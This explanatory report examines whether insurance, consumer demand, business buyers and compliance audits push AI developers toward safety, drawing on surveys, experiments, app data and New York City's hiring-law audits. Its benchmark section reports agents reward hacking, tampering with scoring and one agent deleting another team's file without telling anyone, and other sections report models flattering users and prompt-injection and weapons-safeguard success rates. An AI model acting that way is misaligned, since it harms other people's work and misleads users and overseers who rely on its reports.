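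With a flat premium, though, the precaution would save the company nothing. The company might even become more careless than it was without insurance, since the insurer now also protects the $2 billion the company used to risk losing. Economists call this moral hazard. In Trout's analysis, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to limit moral hazard outweigh it. Those efforts include inspections, conditions on coverage, and losses that the customer must still bear.

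The amount of cover the law requires also matters. If it required only $5 billion, a fair premium in the example would be $5 million a year. Halving the risk would save the company $2.5 million, so it would again refuse to spend $10 million on the precaution. A requirement can therefore look demanding and still produce premiums that don't reflect the full cost of the largest disasters.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, expects insurers to make the most difference for rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than the customer. When a product hurts its own buyers, the market already punishes the seller to some extent, so an insurer has less to add. Trout argues for a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophic risks, rather than a broad one that covers routine risks. The narrow requirement would encourage the major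 developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and would bar each of them from insuring itself through a subsidiary. A joint insurer would see the safety practices of every major developer and could pay for research that no single company would fund. Such an insurer is unlikely to appear without a law, and even then it would cover only accidents, because a company can't insure itself against harm it causes on purpose.

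## What users say they want and what they pay for

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Concern was also common in 2025, when half of US adults told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (cited in Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*).

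This concern creates market pressure only if it affects which products people use and what they pay for them. Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they want, from revealed preference, what they choose. The two can differ even when everybody is sincere. Suppose an assistant costs an extra $10 a month because its developer spends more on preventing misuse. A user who switches to it pays the whole $10, but the misuse would probably have hurt somebody else, and one subscription barely affects what the developer does. She could sensibly decide not to switch and still vote for a law that makes every developer take the same precaution. A poll about government priorities is therefore better evidence of support for binding rules than of what customers will pay for.

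### Putting a price on privacy

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) provides the most detailed recent estimates of what users would pay. In June 2026, 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants each made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, and could refuse both. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether humans would review the user's conversations, whether the company would train its AI on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content. Zou varied price and features independently, which makes it possible to separate their effects.

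The analysis assumes that a plan has some value, V, to the user, and that each unwanted feature and each dollar of price lowers V by a fixed amount. The probability that the user picks plan A over plan B is then:

exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

Suppose each dollar of monthly price lowers V by 0.04 and human review lowers it by 0.45, which are round numbers close to what Zou's results imply. If two plans cost the same and differ only in human review, 39% of users will pick the one with review. To attract half of them, that plan would have to be cheaper by 0.45 / 0.04, or $11.25 a month. This discount is the dollar value of avoiding human review. The researcher infers it from how often respondents accept a feature they dislike in return for a lower price, since they never name the sum.

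Zou's estimates were:

| What the user avoids | Value per month | Value for the least and most sensitive tasks | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 to $15.24 | 29% of choices |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | Roughly constant | 16% |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 to $4.35 | 16% |
| A higher price | – | – | 38% |

Users valued preventing people from seeing their conversations nearly four times as highly as keeping the conversations out of training data, although Zou notes that public debate centres on training. Price was most often the main reason for a user's choice.

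Nobody paid for any of these plans, and people may react less to an imaginary price than to a real one. If real prices deterred respondents twice as much, every value in the table would halve, so the $11.20 would become $5.60, but the order of the features would stay the same. Zou therefore treats the figures as relative valuations rather than market prices. The figures also exclude cases where respondents refused both plans, so they describe people willing to take one of them.

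Users' behavior suggests weaker demand. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had taken, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats. People who knew the training policy had taken 0.34 more measures on average, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with only 0.17 more. Zou concludes that protection depends more on knowledge than on concern.

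This comparison probably overstates the difference, because it sets a yes-or-no question against a single step on a five-point scale. By Zou's estimates, someone at the top of the concern scale would take about 0.67 more measures than someone at the bottom. Knowledge may also be partly a result of taking precautions, since a person who looks for the privacy settings is likely to learn the policy while doing so. But around 80% of users already score four or five for concern, so raising it further would do little to change their behaviour, while most of them could still learn what their provider does.

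Trust doesn't seem to determine market share. OpenAI's ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Google's Gemini for 25% and Anthropic's Claude for 7%. Yet 59% of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT trusted Claude more, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Some of this is probably self-selection, because people who distrust a product are less likely to try it. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users but only 41% of people who knew of it and didn't use it. Claude was the main assistant for a third of coding tasks, which suggests that people choose an assistant largely for what it does well. About two-thirds of ChatGPT's users and four-fifths of Gemini's have no paid plan, so they could reward a safer rival only by switching to it.

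Zou works for Profound, which sells businesses information about how AI assistants present their brands, and so has a commercial interest in this market. A more important limitation for safety is that all three features affect the customer's own conversations, where market pressure should be strongest. If fewer than one in five users have paid for better privacy, it would be surprising if many more paid to protect strangers from a cyberattack.

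### What people reward when they rate answers

Developers also use ratings of individual answers to learn what users want and to train their models, so users can influence a product without spending anything. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared such ratings with what the same people had said was important to them. They used PRISM, a public dataset that other researchers had collected in late 2023. Its participants first scored the importance of several qualities in an AI's answers from 0 to 100. They then wrote their own prompts and rated the answers to each one from up to four models. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

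Safety scored 80.5 for importance, behind helpfulness, factual accuracy and good writing but ahead of creativity and a range of viewpoints. Chen and colleagues then looked for text features that might reflect these qualities. For safety, they counted cautious phrases. They also measured things the survey hadn't asked about, including length, formatting and the language of refusals. They compared only answers to the same prompt, so differences between people and requests couldn't distort the results.

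Answers that were longer by one standard deviation, a measure of how much answers typically varied, were rated 5.6 points higher out of 100 on average. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and the same increase in refusal language with ratings 2.1 points lower. For cautious phrases, the difference was 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The features nobody had asked about explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the text measures of the seven qualities that Chen and colleagues studied.

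A weak link between stated priorities and ratings may mean only that the researcher measured something other than what participants had in mind, and not that people say they care about safety and then ignore it. The count of cautious phrases had almost no relation to how safe participants thought an answer was. A harmless recipe needs no warnings, for example, while instructions for making a poison could contain a dozen.

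To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of each model. They asked, for example, whether people who prioritized creativity also gave higher ratings to models that others considered creative. With the text measures, a one-standard-deviation rise in the priority someone gave a quality had no average effect on how much they rewarded it. With other people's opinions, the same rise increased the reward by 0.85 rating points. So stated priorities do help somewhat to predict what people reward, though the effect is small. It is also an average over seven qualities, so it doesn't show that people reward safety in particular. Part of the improvement may have come from averaging many opinions, which makes a measure less noisy.

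Participants also scored the answer they had liked best on each of the seven qualities. Safety got the highest average score, 85.1, but came only fourth among their reasons for choosing that answer. Perhaps nearly all the answers seemed safe, so safety gave people little basis for choosing between them. If so, a developer would gain little in everyday use from being safer than its rivals.

The penalty for refusals is more worrying, because refusing is one of the main ways a model avoids helping with misuse. Chen and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish refusals that protect somebody from those that are merely annoying, and few participants probably asked for anything dangerous. Even so, a developer that trained on such ratings without correcting for the penalty would teach its model to refuse less. The size of the effect may have changed since 2023, when the models were much weaker and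 had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words.

### Bidding for a better assistant

Two years later, 530 of the PRISM participants took part in a follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each person talked to four AI models without knowing which was which: an ordinary version of Meta's Llama, a version trained on the ratings that all the PRISM participants had given in 2023, a version also adapted to the individual's own ratings, and a Llama model given a written description of the user. After each round of conversations, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10.

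People who expect to haggle have a reason to understate what they would pay. Kirk and colleagues removed that reason by using a bidding rule called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which compares a person's bid with a price that the bid can't influence. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the person buys at that price. Otherwise there is no sale. Suppose a subscription is worth $5 a week to a participant. If she bids $3 and the price is $4, she misses out on a $1 gain. If she bids $7 and the price is $6, she pays $1 more than the subscription is worth to her. Bidding exactly $5 avoids both mistakes.

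The average bid was $2.96 a week, and 18% of bids were zero. Participants offered 43 cents, or about 15%, more for the individually adapted model than for the ordinary one. Training on everybody's ratings accounted for 33 cents of that difference. The instructions described a real sale, but Kirk and colleagues supplied no subscriptions, told participants so afterwards and describe the bids as hypothetical. The average may also be too high because some people misunderstood the bidding rule. Before bidding, participants answered two practice questions about what an imaginary bidder would pay, and bids were about 50 cents lower for each correct answer.

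None of the models offered more safety for a higher price. The two versions trained on ratings attracted higher bids but were more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them when they were wrong, by half a point on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more rating points out of 100. Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether sycophancy itself raised the bids, but the highest bid and the highest rating went to the same model 72% of the time. A developer that followed either would probably make its assistant more sycophantic. Market pressure can make assistants worse in this respect, even though customers themselves get the bad advice, because they may not notice that it is bad.

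Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults what they would pay for AI agents that do tasks such as booking travel or managing money, and the sums were similarly modest. The median answer was $5 a month, and about 30% of answers were zero. People who trusted the agent or expected it to save them money were more likely to be willing to pay. Concern about privacy had no detectable effect on willingness to pay. The researchers asked for a figure without using a bidding rule, and one answer for a one-off purchase was $200,000.

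Researchers disagree about how far to discount such answers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), a paper on training AI with people's stated valuations, cites a 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues to argue that hypothetical and real payments usually differ little. In that review, the median hypothetical value was about 1.35 times the real one, but some studies found far larger gaps. At the median ratio, Zou's $11.20 would correspond to a real payment of a little over $8. Nobody knows whether a ratio drawn from other goods applies to AI subscriptions.

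### The missing price of safety

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI users will pay for a lower risk of severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. None appears to have put safety ratings on competing assistants and recorded which one people buy, either. So there is no direct evidence for confident claims that consumers will or won't pay for safety. A useful experiment would need real payments, because people given imaginary money can express their views as citizens without spending anything of their own.

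The closest substitute is a study of data leaks. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people did a simulated shopping task for small sums of real money. They could earn more by letting an AI personalise their basket, but for most of them this meant their data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would then offer them a worse deal. They later bid, under the same rule as in *PRISM-X*, for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. On average they bid more than the protection was worth in money. This is encouraging for safety labels, but the label in the study was perfectly reliable and protected only its buyer. The paper also cites field experiments in which many consumers refused to pay even a modest premium for privacy.

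How precisely people knew the risk also mattered. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was exactly 30%, about half used the AI, the same as in a comparison group that faced an equal financial risk without a leak. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak drove more of them away. A company with a moderate but well-measured risk might therefore keep more customers by publishing the number, which would give it a commercial reason to test its product.

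*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning that costs the user nothing. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. They saw either no label, a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a statement that this could damage relationships and well-being.

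The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and slightly reduced people's stated likelihood of using it again, by between 0.11 and 0.15 standard deviations. The drop in likely reuse would matter to a developer because it could mean losing customers. But the warnings didn't reliably make people feel less in the right or more willing to repair the conflict, although the results don't rule out a small effect on how right they felt. If a law required such warnings, companies could comply fully and lose a few customers while users' judgement stayed about as distorted as before. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would make people switch to a more honest competitor.

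Other labels may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a trial in which about 1,500 participants discussed public policy with a chatbot. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. The subject may explain the difference, since people probably find it easier to discount an argument about policy than reassurance about their own conduct. The trial's results may also explain why a label that only identifies a chatbot as AI achieves so little. Among participants who saw no label, 98% already knew they were talking to an AI, and almost 30% falsely remembered seeing a label.

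## What buyers and insurers have done

Two decisions by OpenAI give some idea of how customers react when a company changes a product they use every day, which hypothetical subscriptions can't show. In August 2025, ChatGPT users objected when the company withdrew a model that critics said flattered its users. In early 2026, many people deleted the app over the company's deal with the Pentagon.

### The return of GPT-4o

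OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had a reputation for sycophancy, and in April OpenAI had withdrawn an update whose excessive praise drew complaints from many users. The company had trained GPT-5 to be less agreeable, so replacing GPT-4o should have reduced the problem.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5, many users wanted GPT-4o back. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on Reddit, complaints about the launch soon filled the thread (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again, and Altman promised higher usage limits and a warmer tone. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o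 Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

Sycophancy explains only part of the user backlash against GPT-5. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, traced much of the anger to a new router that chose which model answered each question. One of the two models gave up some quality for speed (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025), so some users may simply have been getting worse answers. But OpenAI also promised a warmer tone, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the complaints were only about quality. Some users were also attached to particular models. Less than two weeks earlier, people had held a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that AI companies should now expect such reactions.

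OpenAI hasn't published the number of cancellations, so the size of the threat to its revenue is unknown. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after a reprieve of about six months, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure somewhat understates the model's popularity, because free users couldn't choose it. Even so, a fairly small group of customers seems to have delayed the removal of a model with a known fault, which fits the experimental finding that people rate sycophantic answers higher. Nobody appears to have measured whether the delay hurt anyone.

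### The Pentagon dispute

Six months after GPT-4o's return, ChatGPT users protested against OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, though it barely affected their own conversations. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, and President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI announced a deal that day to replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

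The best public data on the reaction comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives these changes in the United States, each compared with the day before:

| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads | 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Uninstalls | 28 February | +295% | – |
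| Daily users | 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users | 1 March | −5% | +8% |
| Subscription revenue in the app | 27 February | – | +28% |
| Subscription revenue in the app | 28 February | – | +25% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by 60%. On 28 February Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart, and on 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. Uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled in a day, and between 28 February and 3 March they averaged three times the previous month's rate.

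The uninstall figure attracted the most attention, but Lee doesn't say how many people it represents. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app each day, a quadrupling means four in a thousand. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60% while ChatGPT's shrank by 1%. The number of daily ChatGPT users in the United States was only about 2% lower than in the previous week, and the worldwide number rose by 3% on 2 March. Part of the sharper fall on Saturday was probably due to the weekend.

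The dispute accounts for only part of Claude's gain. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's US chart on 28 January and had climbed about a hundred places by 22 February, before Anthropic lost the contract. Lee also mentions a new feature that made switching easier by letting people import their saved information from other assistants. Google's Gemini is a rough comparison because Google took no part in the negotiations. Its US downloads rose by 9%, against a usual daily rise of 2%. Some of those people may have been leaving ChatGPT, but a general rise in interest in AI is unlikely to explain Claude's much larger jump of 51%.

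Some consumers respond to how an AI company's products might affect other people. Switching was easy for them, because both apps they switched between have free versions, and deleting one and installing the other takes a couple of minutes.

The reaction may have influenced OpenAI. Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. OpenAI faced criticism from many sources that weekend, so it is unclear how much customers influenced the decision. The amendment would change the contract's wording, but outsiders have almost no way to check how the military uses a model in classified work.

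The government, also a customer, pushed in the opposite direction. It cancelled a contract with Anthropic because the company wouldn't remove a limit on use, then used its official powers, including a supply-chain designation, to make Anthropic less attractive to other buyers. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, however, an appeals court let the designation stand in a split decision, which Anthropic wants all of that court's judges to reconsider.

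In October, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the litigation ended, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company said customers might delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The warning shows that Anthropic regarded keeping its limits as a commercial risk, despite the good week in the app stores, but it doesn't show that any customer left, because companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

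### Whether the gains lasted

Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March, and there is little later evidence about consumers. In June, Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" (MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*). In Zou's survey, also from June, Claude was still far behind ChatGPT, but it started from such a small base that it may well have kept many of the people who arrived in March.

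Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly after it stood up to the Pentagon, but the dispute made little visible difference to the pace. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. When Anthropic announced a funding round on 12 February, two weeks before it lost the Pentagon contract, it said the figure had already reached $14 billion, a rise of about 56% in six weeks. Over the following three and a half months, revenue grew by an average of about 60% every six weeks.

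The source of the revenue also suggests that the product drove the growth. Futurum Group attributes the growth mainly to businesses and to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and PitchBook (2026) estimates that businesses provide about 80% of revenue. If consumers provide the other 20%, a lasting 60% rise in all of that revenue, matching the jump in app subscriptions, would have increased total revenue by 12%, whereas it rose more than fivefold in five months.

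The dispute could also have attracted some business customers and frightened off others. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $16.95 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Growth was slowing by then, and the company made an operating loss as its costs jumped (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Without the blacklisting it might have sold even more, but any lost sales are too small to detect amid such fast growth. The dispute doesn't seem to have bothered investors much, since in May they put in another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

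### What decides a business purchase

According to PitchBook, more than a thousand businesses each pay Anthropic over $1 million a year. Each has far more leverage than a person paying $20 a month, so if market pressure makes AI safer, that pressure is likely to appear in these businesses' contracts.

Hardly any evidence of what buyers and insurers have done is public. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* names reliability, security and business value as the main concerns for companies adopting AI. That is plausible, but the list doesn't show which concern decides a purchase. The investment site inter.capital claims that Anthropic has become the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare because buyers there check how a supplier is governed and Anthropic publishes safety research. The claim about defence is odd, given what happened in February. The same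 site puts Claude's share of business coding work at between 42% and 54%, against about 21% for OpenAI, so many customers may simply have chosen Claude because it writes good code.

No public survey or set of contracts appears to show that safety has decided a significant number of purchases. A useful study would look at companies that chose between two models of similar price and ability, and check whether they picked the safer one. Researchers would also have to separate security, which protects the buyer, from safeguards that mainly protect other people.

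Switching is also harder for businesses than for consumers. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic's existing business customers increase their spending by at least 40% a year. It notes that contracts keep these customers from leaving, whereas consumers stay mostly out of habit. A company that has built its software around one model would probably tolerate a moderately bad safety result rather than pay to rebuild that software.

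### What buyers can now compare

Until recently, a buyer who cared about safety had to rely mostly on tests that developers ran on their own models. Independent comparisons are now appearing. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published a ranking that showed a hundredfold gap between the safeguards of leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026)). On 1 December the security company Gray Swan launched a broader one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and separate reports on 78 models.

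The benchmark most relevant to business buyers measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it includes tampering with the program that scores the work or crossing a boundary to finish the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. The results include:

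| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In a thousand runs of this test, the best model would cheat about 8 times and the worst about 628 times. Everyday rates are presumably lower, because much ordinary work offers no obvious way to cheat, but a difference this large should matter to anyone who leaves an agent unsupervised. Small differences are less informative. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is weak evidence that it cheats less.

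A developer's general reputation is a poor guide to these scores. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer has to check the specific model. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)).

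A cheating or hijacked agent damages the buyer's own business. Gray Swan also tests whether a model will help someone make chemical or biological weapons, a danger that falls mostly on other people. In the chemical test, a single attempt got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%. The safeguards were less effective against an attacker who kept trying.

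Gray Swan pays for the public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a possible conflict of interest when OpenAI's models rank first. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so outsiders can at least examine the results in detail.

Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety as well as ability. The tracker is only a few days old, and nobody has yet measured its effect on sales. Researchers could check whether Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash lose business customers faster than better-scoring models of similar price and ability. Even if they don't, the tracker might influence developers who dislike coming last in public.

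### What insurers have excluded and covered

Insurers have so far responded to AI mainly by limiting what they will pay for. Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. The office introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest applies to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures a customer or damages somebody's property. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.

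Verisk defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code (Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). That definition would include most chatbots and coding agents. The exclusion removes the same cover whether or not a business tests its chatbot carefully, so businesses get no discount for careful testing.

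An exclusion can still encourage care, because it leaves the business with the risk. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives advice that injures a customer, and a court awards the customer $2 million. Under an ordinary policy, the insurer might pay. With the exclusion, the shop has to pay, so it has a stronger reason to choose a reliable model or ask the developer to share the risk. But if the shop has only $500,000, the exclusion leaves the customer without the other $1.5 million.

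Interest in the exclusions is growing, but it isn't clear how widely insurers use them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). She expects rapid adoption across most kinds of insurance, but said "we just don't know" how broad the exclusions will be. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, was more cautious, noting that insurers show a lot of interest in any new form (Carrier Management, 2026). Policies renewed in 2026 should be the first good evidence of how widely the exclusions are used.

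According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers used to cover many AI losses under policies that didn't mention AI, but they are now writing explicit terms, which more often exclude AI than include it. Another law firm, Jones Day (2026), says that cyber insurance may still cover some privacy claims and business interruptions involving AI, and that policies for company directors may cover claims that a firm exaggerated what its AI could do.

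A few specialist companies make cover depend on an assessment of the AI system. Armilla, a Canadian firm, began selling AI liability insurance backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London in April 2025. It assesses a customer's system before insuring it, and the policy covers claims that arise when the system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, audits AI agents against its own safety and security standard and links insurance to the result. Of the policies described here, these could do the most to reward precautions, because a business with poor safeguards may have to improve them to get cover. No public claims data yet shows whether insured customers have fewer accidents, and even if they do, the reason could be that careful companies are more likely to apply.

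Most of this cover is for ordinary business losses. Trout argued that insurers could do the most about rare accidents large enough to bankrupt a developer, but the market for covering them looks weakest. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident.

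## Audits of whether companies comply with AI laws

A legal duty changes a company's incentives only if somebody can tell whether the company has met it. The fullest evidence on this comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has applied to employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote. The law does not cover the software's developers, and it deals with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. But outsiders have checked compliance with it several times, and the newer rules for frontier developers share one of its main weaknesses, which is that companies have a lot of say in when a requirement applies to them.

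### New York City's hiring law

New York City's AI hiring law covers automated tools such as those that score CVs or rank applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

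The bias audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool advances or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. Suppose 500 white and 200 Black people apply for a job, and the tool advances 150 of the white applicants (30%) and 42 of the Black applicants (21%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that federal regulators have long used, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied with it, though the employer may have broken other laws.

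The legislators relied on publicity to discourage the use of biased tools. Applicants could avoid employers that used them, and employers that feared embarrassment or a lawsuit could ask their suppliers for fairer ones. Local Law 144 is therefore a binding rule meant to create market pressure, and that pressure depends on people seeing the audit results.

Job seekers could have found few audits or notices in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), the first study to measure employers' response, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as determined job seekers would, for up to half an hour per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so about 5% of employers had posted an audit and 3% a notice. The shares were similar among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city. The students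 would have missed any notice sent only to applicants, and employers that recruit at Cornell may not be typical.

These figures suggest, but don't prove, that most employers were ignoring the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, a situation the researchers called "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

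Employers with bad results also have a reason to keep them private. In the reports that the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A single violation that lasted all year would bring at most $547,500 in city fines, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination claim. The threat of a lawsuit therefore undermines the disclosure rule by making it riskier to obey.

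More audits were available by November 2024. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered 116 of them from 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This result is closer to the earlier one than it looks, because the reports in the 2024 study contained about thirty ratios each, and with that many ratios, many audits can contain a low one even if low ratios are rare.

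The audits are often weak evidence. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances half of the men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, which gives women a ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex and all of them were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, depending on how many of the 50 the tool advanced. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could actually be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

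About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some cases the test data were randomly generated scores. The law also allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data. An employer that fully complies may therefore reveal almost nothing about whether it treats applicants fairly.

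### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head at the time told the City Council that the department wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and had not received many complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, published an audit of the agency's first two years of enforcement and judged it ineffective. The agency had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and methods. If all 17 were real breaches, the agency caught about one in seventeen of the breaches in the audits it reviewed, and the deterrence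 calculation above implies that fines would have to be very large to make up for that detection rate. The comparison covers only companies that had published an audit, not employers that published none.

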